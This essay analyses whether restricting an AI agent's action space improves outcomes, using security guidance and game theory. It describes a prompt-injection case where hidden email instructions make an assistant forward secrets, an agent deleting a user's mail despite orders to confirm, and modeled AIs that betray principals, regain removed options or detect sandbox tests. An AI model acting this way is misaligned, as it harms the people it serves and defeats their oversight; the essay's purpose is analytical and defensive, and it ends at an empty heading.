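# Whether Restricting an AI Agent's Action Space Improves Its Outcomes and Safety

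## What an action space is and what it means to restrict one

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions toward a goal over many steps, without a person specifying each step in advance. Its action space is the set of actions it can take in a given situation, and restricting it means removing some of those actions. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, databases, payment systems and code repositories, and whoever connects an agent has to decide how much of each system it can access. Security engineers routinely recommend restrictions. Economists have long studied how people and firms sometimes benefit from giving up options. AI safety researchers disagree about whether restrictions would contain a very capable system.

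An email assistant might be able to read messages, draft replies, send them and delete mail. The mailbox's owner is its principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and who sets its limits. In practice, several parties can each set limits: the developer who trains the underlying language model, the deployer who connects it to tools, and the user who gives it a goal. OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes these three roles.

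*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) divides a language-model agent's action space into text, which does not by itself change anything outside the agent, and actions on an environment, which either fetch information or alter something. Of the assistant's four actions, drafting produces text, reading fetches information, and sending and deleting alter the environment. Which action the assistant takes depends on its policy, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a mapping from the history of everything the agent has observed and done to a probability for each action. Deletion is still in the assistant's action space even if its policy has never led it to delete a message.

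### Removing an action and forbidding it

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her mail. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the arrangement had worked on a small test mailbox but that her real inbox was too large for it. It also reports that she had to run to her computer because she could not stop the agent from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of the instant messages in which she ordered it to stop.

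Yue had told the agent not to delete anything without confirmation, but deletion was still in its action space. A prohibition adds text to the agent's history. It may make deletion very unlikely, but the probability can rise again as the history grows. A penalty changes the agent's goal instead. If training subtracts five points for each deletion, the agent will still delete whenever doing so gains it six points.

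Removing an action sets its probability to zero, whatever the agent has read and whatever its goal. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) formalize this for agents that learn from reward by setting the policy's probabilities for removed actions to zero and scaling up those for the permitted actions until they sum to one. If an assistant would draft with probability 0.4, send with 0.4 and delete with 0.2, removing deletion raises the other two probabilities to 0.5 each. The permitted actions can vary with the situation, so the assistant could be allowed to send to colleagues but not to outside addresses. Programmers who train game-playing systems use the same method to exclude illegal moves. It is usually called action masking (*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 2025).

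Requiring approval is a partial restriction. The assistant can no longer delete on its own, but it can delete with permission, so the strength of the limit depends on the person answering. OpenAI warns that users who must approve many decisions will approve each one quickly and with less thought. It also says that some actions, such as controlling weapons, may need to be prevented outright. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action space, which depends on its tools, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and the degree of human involvement. The two can vary separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

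An action is removed only if something other than the model enforces the restriction; otherwise it is just prohibited. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model software, advises developers to have the downstream system (here the mail server) check whether an action is allowed, rather than letting the model decide. Removing an action also does not rule out its outcome. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and uses it to persuade someone else to do what the agent may not. An assistant that cannot delete messages could ask the IT department to empty a folder.

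### The forms a restriction takes

OWASP works through a case very close to the running example. A developer wants an assistant to summarise incoming mail and picks an off-the-shelf extension that can also send. An attacker then emails the owner a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The developer could have used an extension that only reads, which is a restriction by fewer tools. Or the developer could have connected to the mail service with read-only credentials, which is a restriction by narrower permissions. (OWASP's other remedy, making the owner press "send" on every message, is approval.)

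Limiting an agent's permissions usually restricts it more firmly than removing a tool, because removing a tool matters only if no other tool does the same job. IMDA notes that a computer-use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, can do anything a person could do at the keyboard. Removing such an agent's function for deleting email achieves almost nothing if it can still delete messages through a webmail page. OWASP makes a similar point about extensions that run arbitrary system commands, recommending that a developer who needs an agent to write a file build a tool that only writes files. Both points reflect least privilege, the security rule that a component should have only the authority its current task needs.

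A principal can also restrict an agent's connections to the outside world. The common way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with little or no network access. The extreme version is boxing, in which an AI system can affect the world only through a few narrow channels. Alternatively, the principal can limit the agent to giving advice. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* describes a "propose-only" level for coding agents, which can write a change and submit it for review but cannot merge it into the product. Under the same restriction, the email assistant could draft emails but not send them.

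Missing knowledge or skill also restricts what an agent can do, but this restriction is hard to impose on purpose. OpenAI concedes that developers generally cannot guarantee how a model will behave, with the exception that a model cannot regurgitate a text its developer kept entirely out of the training data. Training a model to refuse, by contrast, changes its policy and may leave the ability intact.

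An agent may also restrict itself through a commitment, a step that visibly and irrevocably removes or binds its own later choices. The assistant would make one if it openly gave up its sending credentials with no way to get them back. Not every loss of options is a safety measure. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) lists hardware failures, changes in regulation and withdrawn software interfaces alongside sandboxing as ways an agent can lose actions.

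### Why losing options should never help

Suppose a customer writes to complain about an order. Score the assistant's choices by their value to the owner:

1. Send a reply: 9.
2. Leave a draft for the owner to send later: 6.
3. Delete the message: 2.

An assistant that shares the owner's scoring and makes no mistakes sends the reply and gets 9. Remove option 3 and it still gets 9. Remove option 1 and it gets 6. No removal gets it above 9, and the reason is general. Write A for the full action space, B for any non-empty part of it, and u(a) for the value of action a:

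If B ⊆ A, then max{u(b) : b ∈ B} ≤ max{u(a) : a ∈ A}.

The best action in the restricted set B is also in the full set A, so the unrestricted agent could have chosen it. The same is true for long tasks and uncertain results, because the unrestricted agent can also follow any policy that uses only permitted actions.

Removing option 3 lowers the assistant's average result when messages vary. Suppose half the mail is junk, for which deleting is worth 3 and the other two actions are worth nothing. The assistant averages 6 per message with all three options and 4.5 without deletion. Economists make the same point about menus. In *Closure operators* (2022), Alice can predict perfectly what she will choose, so she cares only about the best item on a menu. Bob is unsure which item he will end up wanting, so he strictly prefers the longer menu. Like Bob, a principal who sets limits today for mail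 that arrives next month doesn't yet know which options will be best.

Experiments with real systems often agree with the inequality, although this isn't guaranteed because real systems make errors. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) tested a trained system that assembles a team of language-model agents for each question by adding agents, writing instructions and granting tools. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, the paper reports a 9.1% loss of accuracy when the system could only write instructions and a 1.5% loss when it could only grant tools. The system had trained with the full set of actions and was not retrained after the restriction, which probably made the losses larger.

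The gap between those two figures shows that the harm from removing actions depends on which ones are removed. *When Actions Disappear* found that, in small variants of a simplified poker game, an adversary that had learned which actions to remove did up to 4.8 times as much damage as random removal on a comparable scale.

If the inequality were the whole story, nobody would restrict a good agent. But it rests on three premises:

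- Nobody else reacts to what the agent can do. The inequality uses the same u on both sides, so the value of an action must not depend on which other actions are available. Among other decision-makers it often does. A rational agent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, has to ask what others will do given what they believe about its own choice. Customers may write more frankly to a mailbox whose software cannot forward their letters.
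- The agent's goal is the principal's goal. If the assistant maximises something else, its best action may be a poor one for the owner.
- The agent chooses without error. An assistant that means to send but deletes by mistake one time in five averages 7.6 on the customer's complaint. Take deletion away, rescale the probabilities as Langlois and Everitt do, and it gets 9.

When a premise fails, a restriction can help, but it is not guaranteed to. *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?* (Pei, 2016) studies a player who may delete some of an opponent's actions before a game begins. If the number she can delete is capped, she is sometimes strictly better off deleting none.

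### Better for whom, and compared with what

When an agent's goal differs from its principal's, whether an outcome is "better" depends on which of the two goals is the standard. If it is the agent's, "benefit" means only that things go better by the goal the agent's choices serve. OpenAI's white paper likewise assumes that an agentic system can be modeled as having goals, even if its goal is just to follow the instructions it has received.

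The comparison also needs a baseline, either the unrestricted agent or no agent. Suppose training has left the email assistant with the goal of an empty inbox, so it scores deleting at 10, sending at 5 and drafting at 3. Without an assistant, the owner answers the customer herself a few days late, which is worth 4 to her.

| | Value by the owner's goals | Value by the assistant's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
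| Unrestricted use (it deletes) | 2 | 10 |
| Use without deletion (it sends) | 9 | 5 |
| No use | 4 | 0 |

Restricted use leaves the owner and the assistant each 5 better off than not using the assistant at all. Compared with unrestricted use, only the owner benefits, gaining 7 while the assistant loses 5.

People who seem to disagree about restrictions are sometimes using different baselines. OpenAI compares the restricted agent with an unrestricted one when it writes that the safety gained from limits must be balanced against the loss of capability and usefulness. IMDA compares using agents with not using them when it writes that organisations can adopt agents with greater confidence once they manage the risks. The right baseline is whatever would happen without the restriction. An owner who knew about the assistant's goal would never run it unrestricted, since 2 is less than 4, so her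 baseline is having no assistant. An owner who did not know would have run it unrestricted and lost her mail, so her baseline is the unrestricted assistant.

The main positions in the debate differ over which premise fails and what follows. Game theorists have shown that an agent can achieve its own goals better with fewer options when others react to the restriction, because they may trust it more or everyone may move to a better equilibrium (a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own). Economists who study delegation argue that a principal should limit a delegate whose aims differ from hers. Some AI safety researchers go much further and would limit AI systems to answering questions or giving advice, leaving all action to people. Others doubt that such limits would last. They argue that options are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent will try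 to regain any it loses, as the assistant in the table could do to gain 5 points.

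## The case that losing an option can help the agent that loses it

An agent that chooses well can gain from losing an option only if somebody else behaves differently as a result. This often happens in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator's "power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

One of Schelling's examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the seller knows he would pay more, the buyer achieves little by announcing that he won't. But suppose the buyer is acting for a board of directors that has authorised him to spend no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows this. The seller can then take $16,000 or lose the sale. A buyer with full authority might have had to pay several thousand dollars more.

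Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls having the idea that losing an option can help in graduate school, then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that *The Strategy of Conflict* pushed game theorists toward models that specify who knows what and who moves when. He quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who built many of those models, crediting Schelling as the first to point out how much depends on the ability to make a firm commitment.

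### The game of chicken

Two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve they get 0 each, and if they crash they get −10 each. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and nothing in the payoffs determines which driver it will be. (In a third equilibrium, each goes straight one time in ten and averages −0.1.)

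Now one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other driver can see it. She can no longer swerve, so he has to choose between −1 and −10. He swerves, and she gets 1 for certain. In Schelling's own version, a driver speeds up until he cannot stop.

Her gain comes at the other driver's expense, and the action she gave up was the safe one. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Schelling describes the same danger for negotiators who bargain by letter, because each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives.

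*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the worry that a restriction that helps an AI agent can be dangerous for everyone else. An AI system that could bind itself to erase private information would be easier to trust, but the same ability would make threats and extortion more effective. The paper's historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It was meant to deter an attack, but once triggered it would have left little chance of calling off the launch.

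### The deployment game

Being able to make a binding promise can help both sides. Schelling points out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they could not sue. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but they may find no way to make that promise binding.

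A principal deciding whether to deploy an AI agent can face the same problem. Suppose that if she deploys it, the AI then either does the job or betrays her by using its access to serve its own goal at her expense. The AI's payoffs measure how well each outcome serves that goal.

| What happens | Principal | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The principal does not deploy | 0 | 0 |
| The principal deploys and the AI does the job | 2 | 1 |
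| The principal deploys and the AI betrays her | −3 | 3 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last move first. Once deployed, the AI gets 3 from betrayal and 1 from doing the job, so it betrays. The principal can foresee that deploying would get her −3, while not deploying gets her 0, so she does not deploy, and both end up with 0.

If the AI cannot betray the principal, it can only do the job. The principal then gets 2 from deploying it and 0 from not deploying it, so the principal deploys. The outcome is (2, 1), and both are better off than with no deployment. If the AI could choose its own action space before the principal decided, giving up betrayal would best serve its own goal.

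Losing the option to betray lowers the AI's payoff at its own move from 3 to 1. The AI still gains overall, because the principal would never have deployed it with betrayal available. The result holds for other payoffs too, as long as the job leaves both better off than no deployment, and betrayal gives the AI more than the job does but leaves the principal worse off than no deployment.

A promise alone would not work. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a game in which playing "up" gets one player one point more than playing "down", whatever her opponent does. Her opponent therefore expects "up", and his best response gets them 1 point each. If she has to play "down", his best response changes, and she gets 2 points while he still gets 1. If she only says she will play "down", he ignores her, because she would still gain a point by playing "up".

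Real agents keep many permitted actions after a restriction. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) models this more closely than a game with one action left. In its model, a leader first confines herself to a subset of her actions, and then she and a follower choose at the same time. In the deployment game, the principal therefore has to consider what the AI would do instead of the action she removes. If the AI also had a smaller betrayal that gave the principal −1 and the AI 2, removing only the large betrayal would leave the small one as the AI's best action, so she still wouldn't deploy. She has to remove every action that the AI would prefer to the job and that would leave her worse off than not deploying.

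The principal and the AI can also disagree about how tight the restriction should be. Conitzer shows that a player may do best by committing only partially, for example to certain probabilities. Suppose a control in the deployment game let the AI betray the principal at most 39% of the time. The principal would then average 0.05, just enough to make deployment worthwhile, and the AI would average 1.78. The AI does better by its own goal with this control than with betrayal removed entirely, while the principal loses almost all of her gain.

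### When the principal is unsure about the AI

So far the principal has known that the AI would betray her. Suppose instead that she puts probability p on its being treacherous, meaning that it will betray her if it can. Otherwise it is trustworthy and will do the job. If she deploys it unrestricted, she expects

2(1 − p) − 3p = 2 − 5p,

which is positive only if p is below 0.4. The restriction then has different effects on the two kinds of AI.

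| | Unrestricted, p below 0.4 | Unrestricted, p above 0.4 | Betrayal removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal, on average | 2 − 5p | 0 | 2 |
| Trustworthy AI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Treacherous AI | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Above 0.4, the restriction helps everyone, including a trustworthy AI that would never have used the option it lost. The principal can't tell such an AI from a treacherous one, but with the restriction she doesn't need to. Below 0.4, she would have deployed the AI anyway, so the restriction lowers a treacherous AI's payoff by 2 and makes no difference to a trustworthy one.

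Since a trustworthy AI never loses from this restriction, the principal might reasonably become suspicious of an AI that resisted it. If her suspicion rose above 0.4, resisting would get the AI a payoff of 0, so even a treacherous AI would do better by accepting the restriction.

The 0.4 threshold depends on the stakes. If the principal gains g when the AI does the job and loses l when it betrays her, she deploys an unrestricted AI only when the probability of betrayal, p, is below g/(g + l). Raising the loss from 3 to 300 lowers the threshold from 40% to less than 0.7%. So when an agent could do very serious damage, a restriction can lead the principal to deploy it when she otherwise wouldn't, even if it is almost certainly trustworthy.

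*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a similar game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and can hire an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take her savings, so Alice doesn't hire it and neither of them gains anything. By the formula above, she would hire an unrestricted assistant only if she thought the chance of betrayal was below 20%.

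Their remedy is to let Alice test the AI. For $7,000 she can run it in a sandbox and see what it would do. In one equilibrium she tests it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and Bobble has it betray her 7% of the time. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If she could remove the assistant's ability to take the money without impairing its work, both would gain $25,000. Even with testing, there is still an equilibrium in which Alice walks away. Testing also works only if the AI can't tell that it is being tested, or can't act on that knowledge. Still, Alice may be able to test an AI when she can't remove the dangerous action without ruining the service.

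### Why the removal must be visible and hard to reverse

Suppose the developer removes the AI's ability to betray the principal, but she doesn't find out. She still expects −3 from deploying the AI, so she doesn't deploy it, and the AI still gets 0. Schelling calls an unseen limit on the house buyer's authority "a needless surrender of flexibility", since the seller will bargain as if the limit did not exist.

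He also mentions trucks that carry a sign saying the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. The lock stops a driver from opening the truck under threat, but a robber has a reason not to threaten him only because of the sign. An email assistant that can't send mail is of little use to an attacker who wants it to forward secrets, but attackers who don't know about the restriction may still fill its inbox with malicious instructions.

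A principal often has some evidence that an agent is restricted, such as an audit, but can't be certain. Economists have long disputed whether such evidence is enough for the restriction to help the agent. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) describes a 1995 result by Bagwell about two firms that choose how much to produce, one after the other. The first firm normally gains by committing to a quantity. Bagwell showed that this advantage disappears if the second firm sees only a noisy signal of the first firm's choice, as long as any signal could follow any choice and neither firm randomises.

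The same reasoning applies to the deployment game. Suppose the AI can choose whether to give up the option to betray, and the principal has an audit of that choice that is right 99% of the time. If the AI always gave up the option, the principal would be certain that it had, so she would dismiss any bad audit as a mistake and deploy anyway. The AI would then do better to keep the option, betray her and get a payoff of 3. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium outcome is that the principal never deploys.

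That conclusion is strange when the audit has only a 1% error rate, and it depends on the ban on randomising. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) reports that van Damme and Hurkens criticised Bagwell's argument on this ground. If randomising is allowed, the deployment game has another equilibrium, in which the AI gives up betrayal more than 99% of the time and the principal deploys after every clean audit and about a third of the bad ones. The principal's average payoff is about 1.97 and the AI's about 0.99, almost as good as with a perfect audit. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* likewise finds that the first firm keeps an advantage if the noise is small enough. A good audit can therefore be enough, but the principal needs some evidence that does not depend on the AI's word.

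The removal must also last. If the AI can restore its ability to betray after the principal deploys it, she faces the original game again. If a treacherous AI would restore that ability with probability r, her expected payoff is 2 − 5pr. If she is sure the AI is treacherous (p = 1), she should deploy it only if r is below 0.4, or below about 0.007 if she would lose 300 from betrayal.

Schelling notes that other people can undo a commitment too. The house buyer in his example could bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller could then pay the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. A restriction on an AI agent has the same weakness if an administrator can lift it and the agent can send the administrator a persuasive message.

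In the deployment game, the AI must be unable to lift the restriction, but the principal can safely keep the power to do so. The restriction works like a promise to her, and Schelling distinguishes promises from bargaining commitments. When a house buyer commits to a price limit, the seller must not be able to release him from it, or the seller would do so at once and ask for more money. A promise protects the person who receives it, so that person can safely have the power to release the other side.

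A principal can sometimes rely on punishment after the fact instead. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check by watching what a player does, and that courts or the player's reputation could then enforce. The prospect of losing future work could discipline an agent in the same way. But the agent can still take the action, so these penalties are of little use against a betrayal that the principal could not recover from.

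### When useful actions go too

The deployment game understates the downside of restriction because betrayal is the only option the AI loses. In practice, the same tool often serves both good and bad purposes. Preventing an email assistant from sending mail stops it from leaking secrets by email, but also from answering customers.

Suppose the restriction lowers the value of the job from 2 to 1 for the principal and from 1 to 0.5 for the AI. If p is 0.5, she would not have deployed the unrestricted AI, so both sides still gain from the restriction. If p is 0.1, she would have deployed it, so the restriction leaves everyone worse off. Her average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1, a trustworthy AI's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5, and a treacherous AI's falls from 3 to 0.5.

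More generally, a restriction may lower the job's value to the principal by some amount c. If she would deploy the AI even without the restriction, imposing it is worthwhile only when c is less than 5p. If she would deploy the AI only with the restriction, c can be as high as 2. Above 2, the AI is safe but not worth using, and both sides get 0 again. So the more a principal already trusts an agent, the more precisely she needs to target its restrictions.

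### How often losing an option helps

Chicken and the deployment game are hand-picked examples, and it is easy to find games in which giving up an option hurts the player who does it. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) discusses one such game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If only one player gives up defecting, his payoff drops from 1 to 0, because the other player still does best by defecting. If both gave it up, each would get 3. In the deployment game, by contrast, removing betrayal changes the principal's best response in a way that benefits the AI.

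In a large game it can be hard to tell which of these will happen. Sauerberg and Oesterheld ask when giving up actions is certain to leave nobody worse off and somebody better off. They assume only that players never use an action that is worse than another whatever everyone else does, and that players treat games with the same structure alike, not that players will reach any particular equilibrium. Conitzer's "up" and "down" game meets this condition, since losing "up" moves the outcome from (1, 1) to (2, 1). But Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game contains any such removal is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for all large games. This holds even if only one player gives up actions, and even if the only question is whether that player is sure to gain.

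*How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?*, an informal online post, tries to measure directly how often losing an option helps a player. Its author generated random two-player games, with payoffs drawn from between 0 and 1, and computed all of each game's Nash equilibria, then deleted one of the first player's options and recomputed them. Since a game can have several equilibria, the author treated them all as equally likely and compared each player's average payoff before and after the deletion.

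The player who lost the option usually gained less than a third of the time, while the other player gained about half the time. Both figures varied with the size of the game. Losing an option helped the restricted player most often when both players had many options, for example six each. It rarely helped when the restricted player had many options and the other player had few.

Readers of the post objected that the results depend heavily on the choice of games, and one reader warned against applying them too directly to the real world. That objection seems logically sound to me, and it applies especially to AI agents.

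A random game has no action like betrayal, which reliably brings one player a large gain and the other a large loss. The deleted option is also arbitrary, whereas a principal can choose which one to remove. The post measures how often a player gains, not how much, and treats a deletion that changes nothing as a failure to help. Its first run also left out games in which each player has two options, as in chicken and the deployment game, although the author agreed to add them when a reader asked. The results are still a useful warning that an agent has no general reason to expect a gain from losing an arbitrary option.

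### An operations agent with more autonomy

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is a practical counterpart to the deployment game. It is a language-model agent that helps keep online services running, and it has tools, a place to execute code and access to live systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026), two engineers who work on the agent, describe what they learned from a year in production. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is better evidence of how Microsoft thinks about restrictions than of how well they work.

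The engineers already used narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for changes. But if every meaningful action needs approval, they write, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". They wanted to make many more actions safe enough for the agent to take alone. So they assumed that the agent would eventually do something wrong, either on its own or because an attacker had planted instructions in a log file. They moved control out of the model and into the software around it because, they argue, the agent could bypass any control within its reach.

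The post urges readers to restrict the agent's environment instead of the agent, but limits that the environment enforces also remove actions from the agent's action space. In exchange, the agent can take more of its permitted actions without asking. As in the deployment game, the principal allows the agent to do more because she has less to fear from it. Mehta and Agarwal still want human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, where even a small chance that a restriction fails may be too high.

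## The case for restricting every agent at once

In the prisoner's dilemma, if only one player gives up the option to defect, that player does worse, but if both give it up, both do better. So a regulator, or the operator of a platform where many AI agents interact, might help all of them by banning an action for everyone. In *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, Oesterle and Sharon study restrictions that leave every player with the same permitted actions.

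One of their examples is a small version of Braess' paradox, in which closing a road speeds up traffic. Two drivers each choose route a, route c, or a shortcut b. The game is the same for both drivers, so the table gives only one driver's payoff.

| This driver's route | Other driver takes a | Other driver takes b | Other driver takes c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 5 | 1 | 5 |
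| c | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Route b is each driver's best choice whatever the other does, so both take it and get 1 each. If the authorities close b, each driver wants to avoid the other, and they get 2 each when one takes a and the other takes c. But if each driver tosses a coin to choose, they will take the same route half the time and average 1, which is no better than before.

The other example is a Cournot game, a standard economic model in which two firms each decide how much to produce. A unit costs 12 to make and sells for 120 minus the total output of both firms. If its rival makes q units, a firm earns the most by making 54 − q/2, so the only equilibrium is for each to make 36. Total output is then 72, the price is 48, and each firm earns 36 × (48 − 12) = 1,296. If each firm is capped at 27 units, both would like to make more, so both produce 27. Total output falls to 54, the price rises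 to 66, and each firm earns 27 × (66 − 12) = 1,458.

The firms gain because each one's extra units had been lowering the price for the other. But their customers now buy a quarter fewer units and pay 18 more for each. The total gap between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay shrinks by 1,134, while the two firms together gain only 324. A monopoly would also produce 54 units, so the cap has the same effect as a cartel.

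Oesterle and Sharon score a restriction by the sum of the players' payoffs, which leaves out buyers, but their method works with any objective. A regulator who also counted buyers would do the opposite and forbid each firm from making fewer than 54 units. The price would fall to 12 and the firms would make no profit.

### Searching for the best common restriction

A regulator could ban infinitely many different sets of outputs, so Oesterle and Sharon wrote an algorithm, SOAR, to search for the best one. It works as follows:

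1. Find the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff under the current restriction, starting from no restriction at all.
2. For each action the players use in that equilibrium, create a new candidate restriction that also bans the action and a small interval around it.
3. Repeat for every candidate until no actions are left, then choose the candidate whose worst equilibrium is best.

Step 2 saves a great deal of work because a useful ban has to remove at least one action that the players use in the worst equilibrium. Any other ban leaves that equilibrium in place, since players who couldn't gain by switching when they had more actions can't gain with fewer. Closing route a, for example, would still leave both drivers on b.

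SOAR evaluates a restriction by its worst equilibrium because a regulator can set the rules but can't choose which equilibrium the players will settle into. But it covers only equilibria in which no player randomises, so it would leave out the coin-tossing drivers and rate the closure of b a clear success.

In the Cournot game, the best restriction is looser than a cap. It bans only outputs between 27 and 54, a quarter of the range from 0 to 108. If its rival makes 27, a firm would earn the most by making 40.5, but that is banned, and making 54 would earn it no more than making 27. Oesterle and Sharon ran SOAR on Cournot games of many sizes and found that SOAR's restrictions raised total profit by about 12.5%, in line with their theory.

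The proof that SOAR finds the best restriction assumes that every restricted game has an equilibrium and that the algorithm has access to an oracle that computes the worst equilibrium. SOAR worked in the experiments even though the first assumption might not have held. The second is harder to meet in practice, because computing equilibria requires knowing every player's payoffs. SOAR also handles only actions that lie along a single line, such as quantities.

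Sometimes no ban on every agent helps, as in this game adapted from *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024). Two players each choose b or c. They get 4 each if both choose c and 2 each if both choose b. If they choose differently, the one who chose c gets 6 and the other gets 3. Without a ban, both choose c, and banning c would halve their payoffs. Their combined payoff would be highest if they chose differently, but a ban that applies equally to both can't make that happen.

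### Restrictions that change with the situation

SOAR finds one restriction for a game that never changes. Oesterle's thesis extends the idea to settings in which a governing system watches what is happening and changes the permitted actions as it goes. One of his examples combines two overlapping road networks, with some drivers travelling from 0 to 3 and others from A to B. The travel times depend on which roads are closed:

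| Roads closed | Travel time, 0 to 3 | Travel time, A to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 25 |
| The road from 1 to 2 | 15 | 26 |
| That road and the one from 0 to 2 | 18 | 24 |

Closing one road is best when most drivers are going from 0 to 3, and closing both is best when most are going from A to B. Either closure would leave drivers worse off than no closure if most were making the other trip, so a permanent rule would do harm whenever traffic shifted.

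Oesterle also tested whether a system could learn which roads to close. On a simple network of five roads, he trained a governing system by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for shorter journeys. The system received the current delay on each road and could close any of them. It learned to close the shortcut, after which the drivers split about evenly between the two remaining routes and their average travel time fell from about 17 to about 15. The drivers followed a fixed rule of always taking the quickest open route, which made them much easier to govern than agents that were also learning.

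Tolls are the obvious alternative to closing roads. On a random network with 59 junctions, closing a road and charging tolls each cut average travel time by about 3%. But under tolls, drivers who cared more about money had longer journeys than other drivers, while the closure affected both groups about equally. This is decent evidence that restrictions can be fairer than prices, but weaker evidence that they are as effective, because Oesterle had searched for a network in which closing a single road would help.

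### Improving a game without predicting how agents will play

If route b is closed, two drivers who choose the same route get 0 each, instead of the 1 each they would have had with b open. So a regulator who can't predict their choices can't be sure that the closure helps. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that don't depend on such predictions. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it safe if, under some mild assumptions, nobody can end up worse off however the original game would have gone.

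In their setting, several principals each send a representative to play a game. By default, each principal tells her representative to do as well as possible for her. The principals can instead agree to tell the representatives to consider only some of the actions and to value the outcomes differently.

The main example is the Demand Game, in which two countries want the same desert. Each sends a representative who can demand it or refrain, either with or without an army.

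| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand | −3 each (war) | 1 each |
| One demands | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Neither demands | 1 each | 1 each |

If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. The improvement works in four steps:

1. By default, both representatives bring armies. Each does better with an army whatever the other does, so going without one is "strictly dominated". They might then both demand the desert and fight.
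2. The countries tell their representatives to leave the armies at home. This isn't enough on its own. An unarmed representative always does better by demanding, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country that expected to get 2 in the armed game would refuse the deal.
3. The countries therefore also tell the representatives to treat two unarmed demands as worth −3 to each side. The representatives now face exactly the same numbers as they would with armies, so they should make the same choices.
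4. If those choices would have led to war, both representatives now make unarmed demands, and the countries really get 1 each instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

Suppose the representatives would have played the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each makes a demand with probability 1/4. War would then break out with probability 1/16, and the agreement would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know or agree on how the representatives would have played to see that neither can lose from the agreement. Even if each is sure that the other would back down, neither has a reason to object.

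Each country must make its instruction depend on the other's. If one country disarmed unconditionally, the other could send an army and get 5.

The argument rests on the two assumptions from the previous section: the representatives never choose strictly dominated actions, and they treat games with the same structure alike, whatever the actions are called. The second assumption is more doubtful for real agents. A language model, for example, might respond to the word "war" as well as to the payoff attached to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the representatives have no conflicting incentives of their own, so their method protects principals from each other but not from their own agents.

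A third party could use the same reasoning to choose rules for other people's agents. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) analyses a principal who picks which game a group of agents will play. If she can match each outcome of one game to a better outcome of another, she should pick the second, even if she doesn't know which outcome will occur. The paper shows that finding such comparisons can be intractable when the assumptions linking the games are arbitrary, but that under natural assumptions like the two above, an efficient algorithm finds all the comparisons that follow from them.

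### Agreements that others can check

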